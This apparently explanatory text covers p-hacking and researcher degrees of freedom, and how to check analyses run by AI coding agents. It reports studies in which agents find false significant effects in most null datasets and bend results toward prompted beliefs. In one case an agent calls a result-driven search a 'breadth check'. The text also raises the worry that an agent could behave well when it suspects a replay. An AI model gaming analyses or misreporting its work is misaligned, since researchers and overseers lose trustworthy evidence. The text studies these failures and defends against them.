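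Hidden results are likely to be a bigger problem with AI than in drug trials. A late-stage drug trial costs $35 million on average, so a company can afford to hide only a limited number. An AI system can discard thousands of failed simulations at almost no cost, so a public register of its tests would have to draw on a log that the system can't edit.

Drug companies also have more to lose than AI systems do. In 2004, New York's attorney general sued GlaxoSmithKline for consumer fraud over its reporting of paroxetine trials in children. The company later had to post the results of all its sponsored trials online, which gave Sugarman, Loree and colleagues (2014) a complete set of trials to analyze in *The Efficacy of Paroxetine and Placebo in Treating Anxiety and Depression*. Nobody can sue an AI system, and although its developer may be liable, one bad test may do little damage to the reputation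 of a developer that sells thousands of answers.

Those numbers also make close scrutiny harder, because a laboratory can't put as much effort into checking each of an AI's answers as researchers have put into checking antidepressant trials. The reanalysis of Study 329 appeared 14 years after the original report, and the researchers could examine the individual case records of only about a third of the patients. In 2026, Gong, Zeng and colleagues were still studying how older trials with serious data problems affect estimates of these drugs' efficacy in adolescents, in *Comparative efficacy of antidepressants for acute adolescent major depressive disorder*.

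The record of drug trials also offers little guidance on honest mistakes. A drug company knows which result it wants, and most of the reforms limit what it can do to get that result. Registration and lawsuits wouldn't improve the tests designed by an AI system that is honestly mistaken about its answer.

On the other hand, a laboratory with many AI answers to test can run an experiment that drug researchers can't. Oostrom had to rely on cases where different sponsors happened to test the same drugs. A laboratory could take 200 of an AI's answers, let the AI design the tests for a random half, and have outside experts design the rest. If 80% of answers passed the AI's tests and 55% passed the experts' tests, the gap would be very unlikely to be due to chance, including the chance that the AI's half had better answers. The AI might still have designed tests that true answers pass more often,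 so the laboratory should also plant false answers in both halves and compare how many pass.

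## Fixing the analysis before the data are seen

A group that has settled on an experiment, a comparator and an outcome still has choices to make when the data arrive. Suppose it runs test B, the comparison with bacteria whose altered E should not bind the compound, and gives the counts to the AI. The AI could compare survival after 12 hours or after 24, keep or drop a dish that looks contaminated, and pool two batches or analyse them separately. Competent microbiologists might disagree about each of these choices.

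Methodologists call such defensible choices *researcher degrees of freedom*. *P-hacking* is trying analyses until one gives a statistically significant result and reporting that one.

### Four ordinary choices

Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn showed in *False-Positive Psychology* (2011) that these choices can produce evidence for an impossible effect. They had 20 students listen to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental piece, and then asked for their dates of birth. When they adjusted for the ages of the students' fathers, the students who had heard the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger than the others (p = 0.04).

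That report was true, but it left a lot out. The researchers had tested 34 students with three songs and dropped the third. They had asked ten other questions, any of which they could have used as an outcome or an adjustment. They had checked for significance after roughly every ten students, with no plan for when to stop. Without the adjustment for father's age, the p-value was 0.33.

They then simulated 15,000 experiments in which the treatment did nothing, and counted how often at least one analysis gave p < 0.05:

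| What the researcher is free to do | False positive rate |
|---|---|
| Use either of two related outcome measures, or their average | 9.5% |
| Add 10 people per group if the result with 20 is not significant | 7.7% |
| Adjust for gender, or let the effect differ by gender | 11.7% |
| Run three conditions and report any pair, or the trend across all three | 12.6% |
| Choose the measure and the sample size | 14.4% |
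| Choose the measure, sample size and gender adjustment | 30.9% |
| All four | 60.7% |

A simple formula gives a rough idea of why the rate climbs so fast. If a researcher runs *k* independent tests of effects that don't exist, the chance that at least one is significant is

1 − 0.95^k

If each test has a 5% false positive rate, the chance of at least one false positive is 23% for five independent tests and 51% for 14. Different analyses of one dataset overlap, so the real rate is lower than this calculation gives. For example, three independent tests would have a false positive rate of 14%, but the three tests of two related measures had a rate of 9.5%. Combining the options in all four choices gives 3 × 2 × 3 × 4 = 72 analyses, which together raise the false positive rate about as much as 18 independent tests.

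In the enzyme example, a pass on test B raised the group's belief in the AI's answer from 30% to 87%, because only 5% of false answers would pass. If freedom in the analysis let 61% of false answers pass, a pass would raise belief only to 41%, even if every true answer passed.

Simmons and colleagues don't think most researchers who do this are cheating. The right choice is often unclear, and people tend to be most convinced by the choice that produces the result they want. In about 30 psychology articles, Simmons and colleagues found that the cut-off for discarding reaction times as "too slow" ranged from one second to five, and any of those cut-offs would be easy to defend afterwards.

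### When the researcher runs only one analysis

Gelman and Loken (2013) explain in *The garden of forking paths* that a researcher who runs only one analysis is still exposed to these problems when different data would have led them to run a different analysis.

Suppose an AI tries a compound on two strains of bacteria, and the compound does nothing. The AI looks at a graph, sees a bigger difference in strain 1, thinks of a good biological reason to focus on that strain, and runs one significance test at the 5% level. If the difference had been bigger in strain 2, it would have found a reason to focus on that strain instead. Its false positive rate is therefore 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%, the same as if it had tested both strains and reported the better result, even though a log of its tests would contain only one.

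Gelman and Loken apply this to a well-known paper by the psychologist Daryl Bem, who reported that students could sense the future position of erotic pictures but not of other pictures. Critics accused Bem of searching the data for a pattern. He and two colleagues replied that they hadn't, because earlier research had led them to predict an effect for erotic pictures in particular. Gelman and Loken accept this account of his motives but point out that the same theory could have explained students doing *worse* with erotic pictures (because arousal interfered), or men and women responding to different kinds. Bem had fixed a scientific hypothesis in advance, but many statistical results would have counted as support for it.

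Anyone who relies on a p-value has to consider what the researcher would have done with other data, because a p-value depends partly on data that nobody observed. Gelman and Loken admit that it is somewhat paradoxical to criticise researchers for analyses they never ran. They also say the problem would be small in a field with large effects, big samples and precise measurements. If test B kills 99.9% of one strain and none of the other, hardly any choice of analysis could reverse the result.

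### Giving the same data to many teams

Simulations show what flexible analysis could do, but not how much researchers' choices differ in practice. To measure this, several projects have given many teams the same data and question.

In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) gave 29 teams the same data on 2,053 players and 146,028 player-referee pairs, and asked whether football referees give more red cards to players with dark skin. The teams reported *odds ratios*, where 1 means no difference and 2 means the odds of a red card are twice as high for the darkest-skinned players as for the lightest. Their estimates ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a significant effect and nine did not. The teams used 21 different combinations of control variables.

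Brain imaging gives analysts even more choices. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020), in *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, gave 70 teams brain scans of 108 people making gambling decisions and asked for a yes or no on nine hypotheses about activity in particular regions. No two teams processed the data in the same way. On one hypothesis, 84% of teams said yes, on three others only about 6% did, and on the remaining five between 21% and 37% did. For each hypothesis, at least four teams found support using methods from their normal work, so a test designer who wanted a "yes" could have got one for any of the nine with a respectable method.

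In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) asked 73 teams whether immigration reduces public support for social policies such as pensions and health care. Using surveys from 31 countries, 71 of the teams produced 1,253 statistical models. About a quarter of the estimates were significantly negative, 17% were significantly positive, and the rest were not significant. Of the teams' 89 conclusions, 54 rejected the hypothesis, 23 supported it, and 12 said that the data could not test it. The organisers recorded 107 decisions that at least three teams had faced, but these and the researchers' characteristics explained only 5% of the variation in the estimates.

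The organisers of many-analyst projects may have picked unusually ambiguous questions. To avoid this, Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland (2026), in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, drew a stratified random sample of 100 published studies and had at least five analysts reanalyse one claim from each. In 74% of the 504 reanalyses, the analyst reached the original conclusion. In 24% the analyst found no effect or couldn't tell, and in 2% the analyst found an effect in the opposite direction. All the analysts agreed with the original conclusion in 34 of the 100 studies.

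Effect sizes agreed less well. Aczel and colleagues measured them in *Cohen's d*, the difference between two group means in standard deviations. Only 34% of the reanalyses came within 0.05 of the original figure, and 57% came within 0.20. The average effect fell from 0.73 in the original reports to 0.49 in the reanalyses. Some of that fall is expected, because the project selected claims with statistically significant results, and an analysis selected for significance tends to show a larger effect than its alternatives.

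These figures could be too optimistic or too pessimistic. The analysts could read the original papers, which may have made them more likely to use the original methods, and the project left out studies whose results nobody could reproduce even with the original method. But some analysts may have tried to find something new. Nearly half of the experimental claims were confirmed by every analyst who tested them, compared with less than a third of the observational claims. An experiment as simple as test B should leave even less room for disagreement.

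### Different questions, worse analyses and steadier averages

Auspurg and Brüderl (2021), in *Has the Credibility of the Social Sciences Been Credibly Destroyed?*, reanalysed the red-card project and concluded that the teams diverged mainly because the research question was unclear. One team could have asked whether dark-skinned players get more red cards in total, and another whether they get more than light-skinned players in the same position. If dark-skinned players more often play in positions that involve hard tackles, both teams could be right and still report different numbers.

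Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, makes a similar objection to the immigration study. The study had at least two measures of immigration and six of policy support, from jobs to housing, so the teams were testing several hypotheses. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, answer that they wanted to recreate a common situation in social science, where researchers have a hypothesis and some data that might suit it. Both points seem fair. Engzell's objection makes the results less alarming for social science, but the problem remains for a group whose AI has given a vague answer, because the AI can decide after seeing the data which version of the answer it meant.

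Some analyses were also wrong. In the brain-imaging project, seven teams' maps for two of the hypotheses ran opposite to most of the others, and at least four of those teams had failed to separate the response to possible gains from general activity during the task. Some of the immigration teams made mistakes in their code. *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience*, on another brain-imaging method, reports in its title that experience matters. But bad analysts can't explain most of the variation elsewhere. Neither expertise nor other analysts' ratings of quality explained the spread in the red-card results, and Aczel and colleagues found no sign that analysts who rated themselves as more expert agreed more with the original studies.

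The most encouraging objection is that the teams' combined results were more consistent than their separate verdicts. When Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues pooled the brain maps, they found significant activity that the teams agreed on for eight of the nine hypotheses. Most teams' maps were also similar before the teams applied a cut-off for significance. *Go Figure* says people who cite the study have greatly underemphasised this finding. A cut-off can turn a tiny difference into a disagreement, since a team with p = 0.04 says yes and a team with p = 0.06 says no.

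An average helps only if someone reports it. If a group lets the AI choose one analysis out of 70, its result depends on which one the AI picks, however consistent the other 69 are.

### Do researchers find what they want to find?

The immigration study also asked researchers beforehand whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. Breznau and colleagues found that these views explained almost none of the variation in results. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, reanalysed the same data and disagreed. They argued that the earlier analysis had adjusted for the teams' choice of statistical model, even though a researcher's views would affect the result through that choice. Without that adjustment, pro-immigration teams reported more positive effects than anti-immigration teams (p = 0.008). Five design decisions accounted for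 about two-thirds of the gap.

But the gap was small in the raw data and became large only after Borjas and Breznau adjusted for the researchers' disciplines. Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, say that the way the disciplines were coded effectively removed 80 estimates from four teams, all of which contradicted the theory. With those estimates restored, the effect was no longer significant. *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, a commentary that quotes them, reports that 81 of the 84 versions of the analysis they ran showed no significant effect. In *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, Borjas and Breznau deny that there was a coding error and stand by their conclusions.

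A result that appears in three of 84 analyses is weak evidence of bias. But 71 teams, only a few of them opposed to immigration, are too few to rule bias out. So the dispute doesn't show that an analyst's wishes have no effect, particularly if the analyst was rewarded in training for positive results, as an AI may have been.

### Pre-registration and Registered Reports

Simmons and colleagues wanted researchers to disclose more. Their rules include deciding before data collection starts when it will end, listing every measure and condition, and reporting the results with and without any exclusions or adjustments. They thought stricter significance thresholds would not work, because nobody knows how many choices to correct for. Disclosure takes little effort, but it depends on researchers' honesty and doesn't reveal unpublished experiments.

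*Pre-registration* goes further by requiring the researcher to publish a dated record of the hypothesis, design and analysis before seeing the data, much as drug companies now do for trials. If the plan is specific enough, the analysis can no longer depend on the data, which removes the freedom that Gelman and Loken describe.

Researchers often depart from their plans. Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, checked 27 pre-registered studies published in *Psychological Science*. Only two had followed their plans completely, and only one disclosed all of its departures. A departure can be an improvement, for example if an instrument breaks or the planned statistics turn out not to suit the data. Hiding a departure is harmful because readers then trust the result as if the researcher had followed the plan.

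A plan also doesn't make the chosen analysis the right one. The immigration teams all had to submit their plans before running their models, and they still disagreed. Aczel and colleagues expect that pre-registration would stop original studies from reporting larger effects than reanalyses do, but would hardly reduce the differences between reasonable analyses. An AI could also try its analyses on simulated data, or on an earlier dataset with the same quirks, and then pre-register the one most likely to support its answer.

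In a *Registered Report*, a journal reviews the plan before the researchers collect data and agrees to publish the study whatever it finds. Reviewers can therefore improve the test before the study begins, and the agreement removes much of the reward for a positive result. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 Registered Reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the paper's first hypothesis in 44% of the Registered Reports and 96% of the ordinary papers.

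That gap is too large to be chance, but p-hacking isn't its only cause. Ordinary journals also reject negative results, and researchers never write up many of them. Researchers may choose Registered Reports for claims they already doubt, and many of the Registered Reports repeated earlier studies. Still, for 96% of psychologists' hypotheses to be supported without p-hacking or selective publication, nearly all of the hypotheses would have to be correct and the experiments would need very high statistical power.

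### Running all the reasonable analyses

A *multiverse analysis* reports the results of every reasonable combination of analysis choices instead of just one. Suppose the group in the enzyme example can't decide between two ways of counting bacteria, three rules for excluding dishes, two time points and two ways of combining batches. That makes 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 24 analyses, which a computer can run in seconds. A *specification curve* plots the 24 results from smallest to largest, with marks under each result to show which choices produced it. If the answer passes in 22 analyses and both failures use the 12-hour count, the group can investigate why the result might differ at 12 hours.

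The share of analyses that pass depends on who made the list, so it is not a probability. Someone who wants a pass can add minor variations of a favourable analysis until they outnumber the rest. Even a long list may not settle an argument: Auspurg and Brüderl call their 81 alternative analyses reasonable, but Borjas and Breznau dispute their criticisms. Someone other than the AI should therefore write the list before the data arrive.

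All 24 analyses also come from the same experiment. If the group had run test A, the killing test, all 24 would show dead bacteria, and the AI could truthfully call its result robust.

### A plan for the enzyme test

Before running test B, the group could write a plan like this (the numbers are only illustrative) and store it where neither the group nor the AI can alter it:

| Decision | What the plan says |
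|---|---|
| Claim | The compound kills the bacteria by blocking E. A pass would also fit the idea that E turns the compound into a poison. |
| Dose | Twice the lowest dose that killed 99% of ordinary bacteria in preliminary runs. |
| Sample | Eight cultures of ordinary bacteria and eight with altered E. Nobody adds cultures after counting starts. |
| Controls | Both strains must grow equally well without the compound, and an unrelated antibiotic must kill both. Otherwise the run is invalid. |
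| Measurement | A technician who doesn't know the strain or the treatment counts live bacteria at the start and after 24 hours. |
| Exclusions | Only contaminated cultures, which the technician identifies before learning the strain or treatment. The report also gives the result with them included. |
| Pass | At least 99% of ordinary bacteria die in seven or more of their eight cultures, and more than half of the altered bacteria survive in seven or more of theirs. |
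| Fail | At least 99% of both strains die in seven or more of their eight cultures. |
| Any other result | Inconclusive, which does not count as a pass. |
| Repeats | One more run if the controls fail, and none otherwise. The report includes every run. |

If the technician then finds that the altered bacteria grow slowly, and the group thinks a 36-hour count would be fairer, the group can add one. The report should say when the group made the change and whether anyone had seen the counts by then. It should also give the 24-hour result, which still decides whether the answer has passed.

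## Correcting for an AI agent's choice of analysis

A plan as detailed as the one for the enzyme test leaves an AI few choices. But many researchers give a dataset and a question to a *coding agent*, a language model that writes and runs its own code, and let it choose the analysis. According to a survey cited in *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026), 39% of economists regularly used coding agents by early 2026.

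An analysis that used to take weeks can take an agent minutes, so the agent can try far more analyses than a person would. But researchers can reset an agent, give it slightly different data and see whether it chooses the same analysis, which they can't do with a human analyst.

### What agents report when there is nothing to find

Gunsilius and colleagues simulated trials of an employment programme with 2,000 participants. The data included nine outcomes, such as earnings and psychological distress, each measured after 6 and 12 months. The programme had no effect on any of them. The researchers asked AI agents for one "compelling, defensible finding" and let them explore the data as they saw fit. GPT-6-Luna reported a statistically significant effect in 98% of the datasets, GPT-6.1-Sol in 88%, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 74% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 54%.

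Eighteen independent tests would produce at least one false positive about 60% of the time. The agents could also choose subgroups and adjustments, and the last three agents typically corrected for more than 300 tests, by their own counts. If an agent reports a significant effect 98% of the time when none exists, its report has a likelihood ratio of at most 1/0.98, or 1.02, so it is almost no evidence that the effect is real, about as little as the killing test provides.

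An earlier study, *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026), varied the wording of the request. It ran four models from 2025 nearly 5,000 times on three datasets, including the red-card data, using five personas that ranged from one that called the hypothesis implausible to one that encouraged p-hacking. The share of runs in which the model declared the hypothesis supported was 34 to 66 percentage points higher with the p-hacking persona than with the skeptical one, depending on the dataset. An AI auditor rejected 57% of the runs with the p-hacking prompt and 23% of those with a neutral one, but the persona still affected the results among the runs that passed.

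In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents different beliefs but the same data and the same instruction to analyse it rigorously. For example, one persona thought that immigration weakens support for the welfare state and another thought that it strengthens that support. Each agent ran ten rounds of ten analyses and then chose one of the hundred to report. The personas reached different conclusions on all four questions in the study, which were about immigration, coffee, social media and gut bacteria. On immigration, the gap between them was 72% as large as the gap between human teams with opposing views.

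The logs show that the opposing personas got nearly identical results in the first round. Two agents then saw almost the same negative association between immigration and welfare support. The anti-immigration agent took it as evidence for its view, while the pro-immigration agent attributed it to differences between countries and adjusted for them. The gap between the personas' results grew over the ten rounds and widened again when the agents chose what to report. Some of the gap remained even after the researchers shuffled the immigration figures, so a real effect can't explain all of it.

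A reader of the final reports would have had trouble spotting this. An AI reviewer found no major methodological error in 86% of the 160 reports. Human reviewers with PhD-level training in statistics checked 40 of the reports, and a majority of reviewers passed 31 of those.

### Why other studies found much less bias

*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) used the same immigration question and got a very different result. The study ran Claude Code (with Opus 4.7) and Codex (with GPT-5.5) 20 times under each prompt. When the prompt told the agents that they believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policies, the average estimate hardly moved. When it told them to select the results that best fitted that hypothesis, the estimates still changed little, but Claude Code declared the hypothesis supported in 18 of 20 runs instead of 2. For Codex,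 the number rose only from 3 to 5.

Some agents also resist requests to p-hack. According to Miao and colleagues, *Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?* (Asher and colleagues, 2026) shows that ordinary or directional wording shifts estimates only modestly, and that inflating them takes explicit prompting of the kind used to jailbreak a model. When Gunsilius and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 for the most statistically compelling finding in a real dataset, it still looked at about 30 results but declined the request because "picking the smallest p-value from about 30 looks would overstate the evidence".

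These studies conflict less than they seem to, because they asked the agents for different things and measured different parts of the output:

| Study | What the prompt added | What the researchers measured | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miao and colleagues | A belief | The estimate each agent chose to report | Large |
| Alizadeh and colleagues | A belief | Average of all estimates, and the verdict | Little on either |
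| Alizadeh and colleagues | An instruction to select supporting results | Average of all estimates, and the verdict | Little on estimates; large on Claude Code's verdicts |
| Bertran and colleagues | Anything from doubt to encouragement to p-hack | The verdict | 34 to 66 points |
| Gunsilius and colleagues | A request for a compelling finding | Whether the reported result was significant | 54% to 98% false positives |

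An average over every analysis an agent runs can hide selection of the results that support its conclusion. Claude Code fitted about 53 models per run with the neutral prompt. If an agent bases its conclusion on the few of its 53 analyses that fit the hypothesis, the average of all 53 stays the same.

That can't be the whole explanation, because the personas in Miao and colleagues' study also differed in which analyses they tried. The models seem to have changed too. Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the immigration experiment with the original prompts and a corrected version of the data. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model used in the original study, again followed its personas. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, none of the pro- or anti-immigration agents reported a significant result that matched its persona. But GPT-6-Luna also found a significant effect in 98% of the empty datasets, so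 newer models may ignore a stated belief and still act on a request for an impressive result.

The verdicts are the easiest part for a group testing an AI's answer to fix. With the neutral prompt, 11 of Claude Code's 20 plans stated a rule for deciding whether the data supported the hypothesis. When Claude Code was told to select supporting results, only 8 of 20 plans did, and it declared support in at least 10 of the 12 runs without a rule. A success criterion written by someone else, like the "pass" row in the enzyme test plan, would have taken that decision away from the agent.

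### Replaying the agent

If an agent has already chosen its analysis, Gunsilius and colleagues propose correcting the p-value for that choice. Suppose the agent reports p = 0.03. If the null hypothesis is true and somebody fixed the analysis in advance, a p-value of 0.03 or less would occur 3% of the time. But this agent saw the data first. The group needs to know how often the p-value would be that low *among the cases where the agent reports this analysis*. Bayes' rule gives the answer, with every probability calculated as if the null hypothesis were true:

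P(p ≤ 0.03 | chosen) = P(p ≤ 0.03) × P(chosen | p ≤ 0.03) / P(chosen)

The first term on the right is 0.03. The remaining fraction is the *selection multiplier*, λ. It measures how much more likely the agent is to choose the analysis when its p-value is 0.03 or less than it is in general. So

corrected p-value = reported p-value × λ

If λ is 2, the corrected p-value is 0.06, which is no longer significant at the usual level.

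Counting cases gives the same result. Imagine 10,000 datasets with no real effect, where the analysis would give p ≤ 0.03 in 300. Suppose the agent chooses this analysis for 1,000 of the 10,000 datasets (10%), including 60 of those 300 (20%). Then 60 of the 1,000 reports, or 6%, have p ≤ 0.03.

If an agent's choice of analysis doesn't depend on the result, λ is 1 and the p-value needs no correction. But suppose an agent reports the analysis only when p is 0.03 or less. Then λ is 1/0.03, about 33, and the corrected p-value is 1. The report is no evidence, because the agent would never have reported this analysis with a worse result.

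Nobody has 10,000 datasets known to contain no effect, so the researchers estimate λ by replaying the agent:

1. They save the code for the agent's analysis and draw many random subsamples of the data, each with perhaps a tenth of the participants.
2. They run the saved code on every subsample and sort the subsamples by whether the p-value is at most 0.03.
3. They give subsamples from both groups to fresh copies of the agent, with the original prompt, and record how often each copy chooses the same analysis.

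If the copies choose it in a share a₁ of the favourable subsamples and a share a₀ of the others, then

corrected p-value = 0.03a₁ / (0.03a₁ + 0.97a₀)

The null hypothesis sets the weights at 0.03 and 0.97, so the replays are needed only for the two shares. In the example above, a₁ is 0.20 and a₀ is about 0.097, which again gives 0.06.

Gunsilius and colleagues tried this on data from a 1994 study of fast-food restaurants before and after New Jersey raised its minimum wage. Asked for the most statistically compelling finding, GPT-6-Luna reported that the rise had increased employment (p = 0.025). Fresh copies chose the same analysis in 12.6% of the favourable subsamples and 7.2% of the others, which gives a λ of 1.72 and a corrected p-value of 0.043. Because the number of replays was limited, the corrected value could be as high as 0.052, so the finding narrowly missed significance at the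 0.05 level.

For Claude Sonnet 5.5, λ was almost exactly 1 on the same data. Sonnet sometimes recognised the famous study, but disguising the data made hardly any difference. However, Sonnet reported false effects in 74% of the simulated trials, so a group couldn't certify it as free of selection and would have to work out the correction again for each task.

In the simulated trials, the correction cut GPT-6-Luna's false positive rate from 98% to 5.1%. It also cut the rate from 97% to 5.9% on data from three published studies. The researchers had made sure that the treatment in these data could not have an effect, by shuffling who received it or inventing a treatment nobody had received.

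### What replay costs and where it fails

The replay correction misses some real effects. When Gunsilius and colleagues added a true effect on employment, replay detected it 49% of the time, compared with 79% for a test fixed in advance. With a larger effect, the figures were 88% and 99%. A group that knows beforehand what it wants to test should write a plan, and use replay only when no plan was written.

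Replay also takes a lot of computing. The simulations used 240 to 640 replays to correct one p-value, and the minimum-wage example used 3,000. Running 640 replays would cost about $1,100 at the $1.68 per run that Miao and colleagues paid for a different task.

The method works only if the agent chooses the same analysis reasonably often. In 19 of 99 simulated trials, none of the 640 fresh copies of the agent chose it again, so the method produced no estimate and the researchers treated the result as not significant. A prompt like "find me something interesting" makes this failure more likely.

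Another assumption is that the agent responds to a subsample roughly as it would to the full data. This can fail if the agent chose its analysis because of a weak pattern in the full data, since that pattern may disappear in a tenth of the data. λ would then come out too low, and more replays wouldn't correct it. The participants, or groups such as countries, also have to be independent of one another, which rules out most time series and maps.

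The correction covers only the agent's choices. If a person reads the first result, rewrites the prompt and asks again, the replays will leave out that person's influence. The correction also works only if the agent describes its analysis truthfully and it or another model correctly judges whether two analyses match.

An agent that tried to get its answer accepted would be harder to correct for, because it could distort the estimate by behaving well whenever it suspected a replay. The researchers gave each copy its own workspace with no sign of the others, but in early trials the agents detected that the sample size in the documentation didn't match the data, so the researchers had to change the documentation for every subsample.

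### Why an agent's own correction is not enough

Many agents already adjust for the number of tests they have run. The simplest adjustment, the *Bonferroni correction*, multiplies each p-value by that number. It is valid if the list of tests is fixed before anyone sees the data and includes everything the agent might report.

An agent's list of analyses depends on what it found. On the minimum-wage data, GPT-6.1-Sol listed 26 analyses, and correcting for them raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. In 200 runs on versions of the data with shuffled treatments, the number it listed ranged from 12 to 1,252. When Gunsilius and colleagues replayed the agent on subsamples, it reported 129 different analyses. So the list of 26 was too short for a valid correction, even though using it removed nearly all the evidence for a result that had a p-value of 0.053 under the replay method.

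The adjustment can also be too small. Suppose an agent runs five tests and reports one that it almost never chooses unless the result is significant. Multiplying by five won't be enough if λ is 19, which was the median for GPT-6-Luna in the simulated trials.

Agents don't apply their corrections consistently either. GPT-6-Luna adjusted 58% of its significant findings in those trials. The other three agents adjusted nearly all of theirs, but none of the four ever gave the adjusted figure as its headline p-value. The opening of the report mentioned the adjusted figure for only 7% to 25% of significant findings, depending on the agent.

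An agent's description of its own search may be unreliable too. On the immigration data, GPT-6-Luna ran the same regression on six outcomes and chose the one with "the clearest negative estimate". This choice plainly depended on the results, but the agent described the search in its log as a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision". The replays gave a λ of 2.42, which raised the p-value from 0.012 to 0.030. The finding remained significant at the 5% level.

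### The m-value

The replay method varies the data and watches one agent's choice. Miao and colleagues do the reverse by keeping the data fixed and varying the analysis. Their *m-value* measures how unusual a reported result is among the analyses that others might reasonably have run:

m = 2 × the smaller of (share of analyses with a result at or below the reported one, share at or above it)

If 30 of 1,000 reasonable analyses give an estimate at least as high as the reported one, m is 2 × 0.03, or 0.06. Doubling accounts for estimates that are unusually low as well as unusually high.

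Miao and colleagues get the other analyses through a procedure they call *Agentic Bootstrap*. Agents with opposing and neutral personas analyse the data many times and log everything they try, and an AI reviewer removes analyses with major errors. For the immigration question, 60 runs produced about 6,000 analyses, of which 4,392 passed this review, at a cost of about $100. A group can use the same collection to judge any number of reports on that question.

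The middle 95% of results in the collection ranged from 5.3 standard errors below zero to 2.9 above it, so a reader who saw only one analysis might have found strong evidence that immigration reduces support for welfare or fairly good evidence that it increases support. Of the analyses that human teams had reported, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the 5% or so expected if the teams had drawn their analyses at random from the collection.

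A low m-value is a reason to ask why the analyst made those choices, but it doesn't show that the result is wrong. The analyst may have been the only one to notice a fault in the data. A high m-value isn't evidence of a real effect either, because most of the analyses may share the same mistake.

The m-value also depends on which personas are in the comparison. Gunsilius and colleagues point out that adding an extreme anti-immigration persona could make an extreme anti-immigration result look ordinary, without any change to the data or the result. If the AI under test ran the comparison, it could lower or raise the m-value by choosing the personas. Newer models that ignore their personas might also explore a narrower range of analyses. When Miao and colleagues rebuilt their collection with a different model, the two versions agreed on whether m was below 0.05 for 93% of the human analyses,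 which is reassuring for models of that generation.

The m-value can miss selection that the replay method detects. GPT-6-Luna's immigration finding had an m-value of 0.23 because many other agents got similar results. But the λ of 2.42 shows that GPT-6-Luna favoured that analysis when the p-value was low.

### Choices missing from the list

Plans, multiverse analyses and the m-value all rely on someone's judgment about which choices matter. Miao and colleagues told their agents to vary seven kinds of choice, including the outcome, the sample and the control variables. Bertran and colleagues sorted their agents' decisions into a fixed list of categories afterwards. In one part of their data, a third of the 1,120 decisions they extracted didn't fit any of the categories.

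*ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) builds its list of analysis decisions from the code. The system uses language models to mark whether each line of an analysis script is part of a decision, and matches the decisions to the written report. It then groups decisions that answer the same question. Two options count as rivals if a competent analyst couldn't use both in one script, and a person settles doubtful cases.

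They applied this to 204 of the AI runs on the red-card data and 19 of the human analyses. Between 7% and 9% of the decisions appeared in the code but not in the report, so someone reading only the report could not have questioned them. The system also found 17 choices that at least a quarter of the analyses faced and on which they split. Together, these choices predicted about 26% of the variation in the AI agents' verdicts but only 3% of the variation in their effect sizes. The most influential choice was how the agent calculated its standard errors, which affects whether a result counts as significant.

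ForkSCOPE is mainly useful to a test designer for preparing the next plan. It doesn't correct a p-value or identify the right option. A group could let several agents analyse simulated data, chart the choices they make, and settle those choices before the real data arrive. The chart would still leave out any choice that none of the agents made.

### Pre-registering for a model that does not exist yet

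In some studies, a language model produces the data as well as analysing them. Suppose the group in the enzyme example runs the dye test and asks a model to read the technicians' notes and label each culture "torn" or "intact". The group, or an AI working for it, could reword the prompt until the labels supported the answer being tested. Ordinary pre-registration does little to prevent this, because anyone can try prompts on an existing model in private and then register the one that worked.

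Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, suggest committing to a model that nobody can try yet. The researcher develops the procedure on current models, then registers the exact prompt, settings, analysis and rules for which future models are eligible. Only the result from the first eligible model released afterwards counts.

Thomas and colleagues tested this on two tasks where they knew the truth. In one, models labelled peer reviews from 2020 as written by humans or by AI, although people had almost certainly written them all. In the other, models compared people's food diaries for two consecutive days and said which day had fewer calories. The later day had fewer calories about half the time. They tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models, and counted a "hack" when a model labelled at least 3% of the reviews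 as AI-written or chose the later day at least 53% of the time.

On the next model, 17 of 23 hacks failed in the review task and 32 of 44 failed in the diary task. Thomas and colleagues registered their own experiment too, and 6 of the 7 hacks that had worked on the last model before registration failed on the first model after it. Even if a researcher deliberately registered the most promising set-up, the protocol stopped at least 60% of hacks. It detected real effects about as often as a repeat test on the same model did.

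The baseline for these rates is the share of all usable combinations of model and set-up that crossed the threshold. In the diary task, the baseline was 24%, and 27% of the hacks crossed the threshold again on the next model. Success on one model therefore gave a researcher almost no advantage on the next, which is what the protocol is meant to achieve. In the review task, the baseline was 12% and the rate for hacks was 26%, so some hacks carried over.

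The thresholds were also low. A share of 53% in 100 diaries could easily be due to chance, and only two of the 184 usable combinations reached 59%, the level that Thomas and colleagues give for statistical significance. The experiment provides little evidence about whether a strong hack, such as one that moves the share to 80%, would carry over.

The protocol adds little burden apart from the wait for the next model release. Among the models in the study, the median wait after registering on a random day would have been about 10 days. The researcher also has to accept whatever model comes next, although the registration can require a minimum score on a relevant test. A dishonest researcher could register many prompts privately and reveal only the one that worked, so a registry needs to make every registration public eventually.

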